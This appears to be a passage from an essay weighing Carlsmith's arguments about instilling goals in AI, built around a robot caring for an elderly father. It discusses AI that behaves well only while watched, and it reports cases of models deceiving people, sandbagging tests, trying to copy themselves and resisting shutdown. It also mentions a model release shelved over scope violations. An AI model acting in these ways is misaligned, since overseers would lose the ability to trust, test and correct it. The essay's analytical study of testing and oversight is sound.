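The advantage also depends on the instructions. If the daughter tells the robot to give her father the best possible life, the robot again has a distant outcome to maximise. An AI that used human values as a filter, rejecting whatever nearly everyone would call cruel, might tolerate more error than an AI carrying out her instruction. Part of the advantage Carlsmith describes therefore comes from applying a target in a limited way, and developers might be able to apply values that way too.

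### Whether anyone could tell

Developers can correct a failure only if they notice it. Yudkowsky argues, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. If the robot wrongly believes that the path is dry, it may slip and learn that it isn't. But if it wants the father to be quiet rather than content, a quiet father satisfies its goal and nothing in its surroundings will show it that the goal is a mistake, so any correction has to come from people.

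That much is true of every target, but some targets are far easier to check than others. If the instruction is "phone me before he goes out if there is ice", the daughter can compare the phone log with the weather record. If the target is letting him live the way he wants, she may not be able to tell whether he is contented or has just given up complaining. Developers can reward the right behaviour and punish the wrong behaviour much more accurately in the first case. The third premise is therefore false here, at least for the part of instilling a target that depends on accurate feedback.

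Accurate feedback isn't enough, however. Carlsmith divides the problem into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue.
2. Make sure that it isn't just pretending in order to pass.
3. Learn how its behaviour carries over to situations where it could go rogue.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those situations.

A clear target helps with the first and last steps. It helps much less with the second, because an AI that was only pretending could phone the daughter every icy morning and stop once nobody was checking. Carlsmith also admits that strange motives would make the third step harder, because people would find them harder to predict. Something like the third premise still holds, because whatever the target, developers have to decide whether to trust behaviour they have seen only in safe conditions.

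Carlsmith complains that many pessimists treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. A commenter answered that good behaviour proves little while an AI has no chance to escape control, since an AI that only wanted rewards would behave well too. The strength of this reply depends on how much more likely a trustworthy AI is to pass the test. Suppose we start out evenly divided between the two possibilities. If a trustworthy AI would pass 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 90 percent of the time, then after a pass the chance that the AI is trustworthy is

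0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51.

If the untrustworthy AI would pass only 30 percent of the time, the chance that an AI that passes is trustworthy rises to 0.76. Passing a test is therefore good evidence of trustworthiness when a badly motivated AI would probably have failed it. Developers can make such an AI more likely to fail by testing situations in which breaking the rule seems to bring an advantage and nobody seems to be watching.

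### Rules that models know and still break

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that a model can know a target without following it. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, GPT-5 Thinking judged that about one in nine of its own answers broke OpenAI's Model Spec, so it could recognise failures it had not avoided. But it had extra notes when grading, so it may have failed in some cases because it misunderstood the spec when answering.

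Mahajan and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model follows priorities it can state. They found that reminding models of their own rankings often didn't help them follow those rankings. But a model's ranking may be a poor summary of how it decides, as a person's often is. If so, the models described their priorities unreliably rather than abandoning a target they had adopted.

Carlsmith lists more serious cases of misbehaviour, in which models deceived people, hid their abilities in tests, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resisted shutdown. He thinks they mostly did so for reasons people can understand, such as being helpful or finishing the task. If he is right, developers partly instilled one aim but failed to instil the limits on it. A robot that hides the father's keys to prevent a fall would be making a similar mistake.

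In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within scope is central to following instructions, so even this supposedly easier target is hard to instil reliably in a very capable system. But the decision doesn't establish whether the model misunderstood its limits, forgot them during a long task or gave more weight to finishing the task, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

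These cases also don't show whether human values would have been harder to instil. In a fairer test, researchers would train copies of one model on different targets with the same amount of data, then offer each copy some advantage for departing from its target. One copy might learn to phone the daughter whenever there is ice, and another to protect her father's independence. The researchers would have to score the second copy only on cases where people agree about what independence requires. Otherwise they couldn't tell a failure to adopt the target from a disagreement about what it means.
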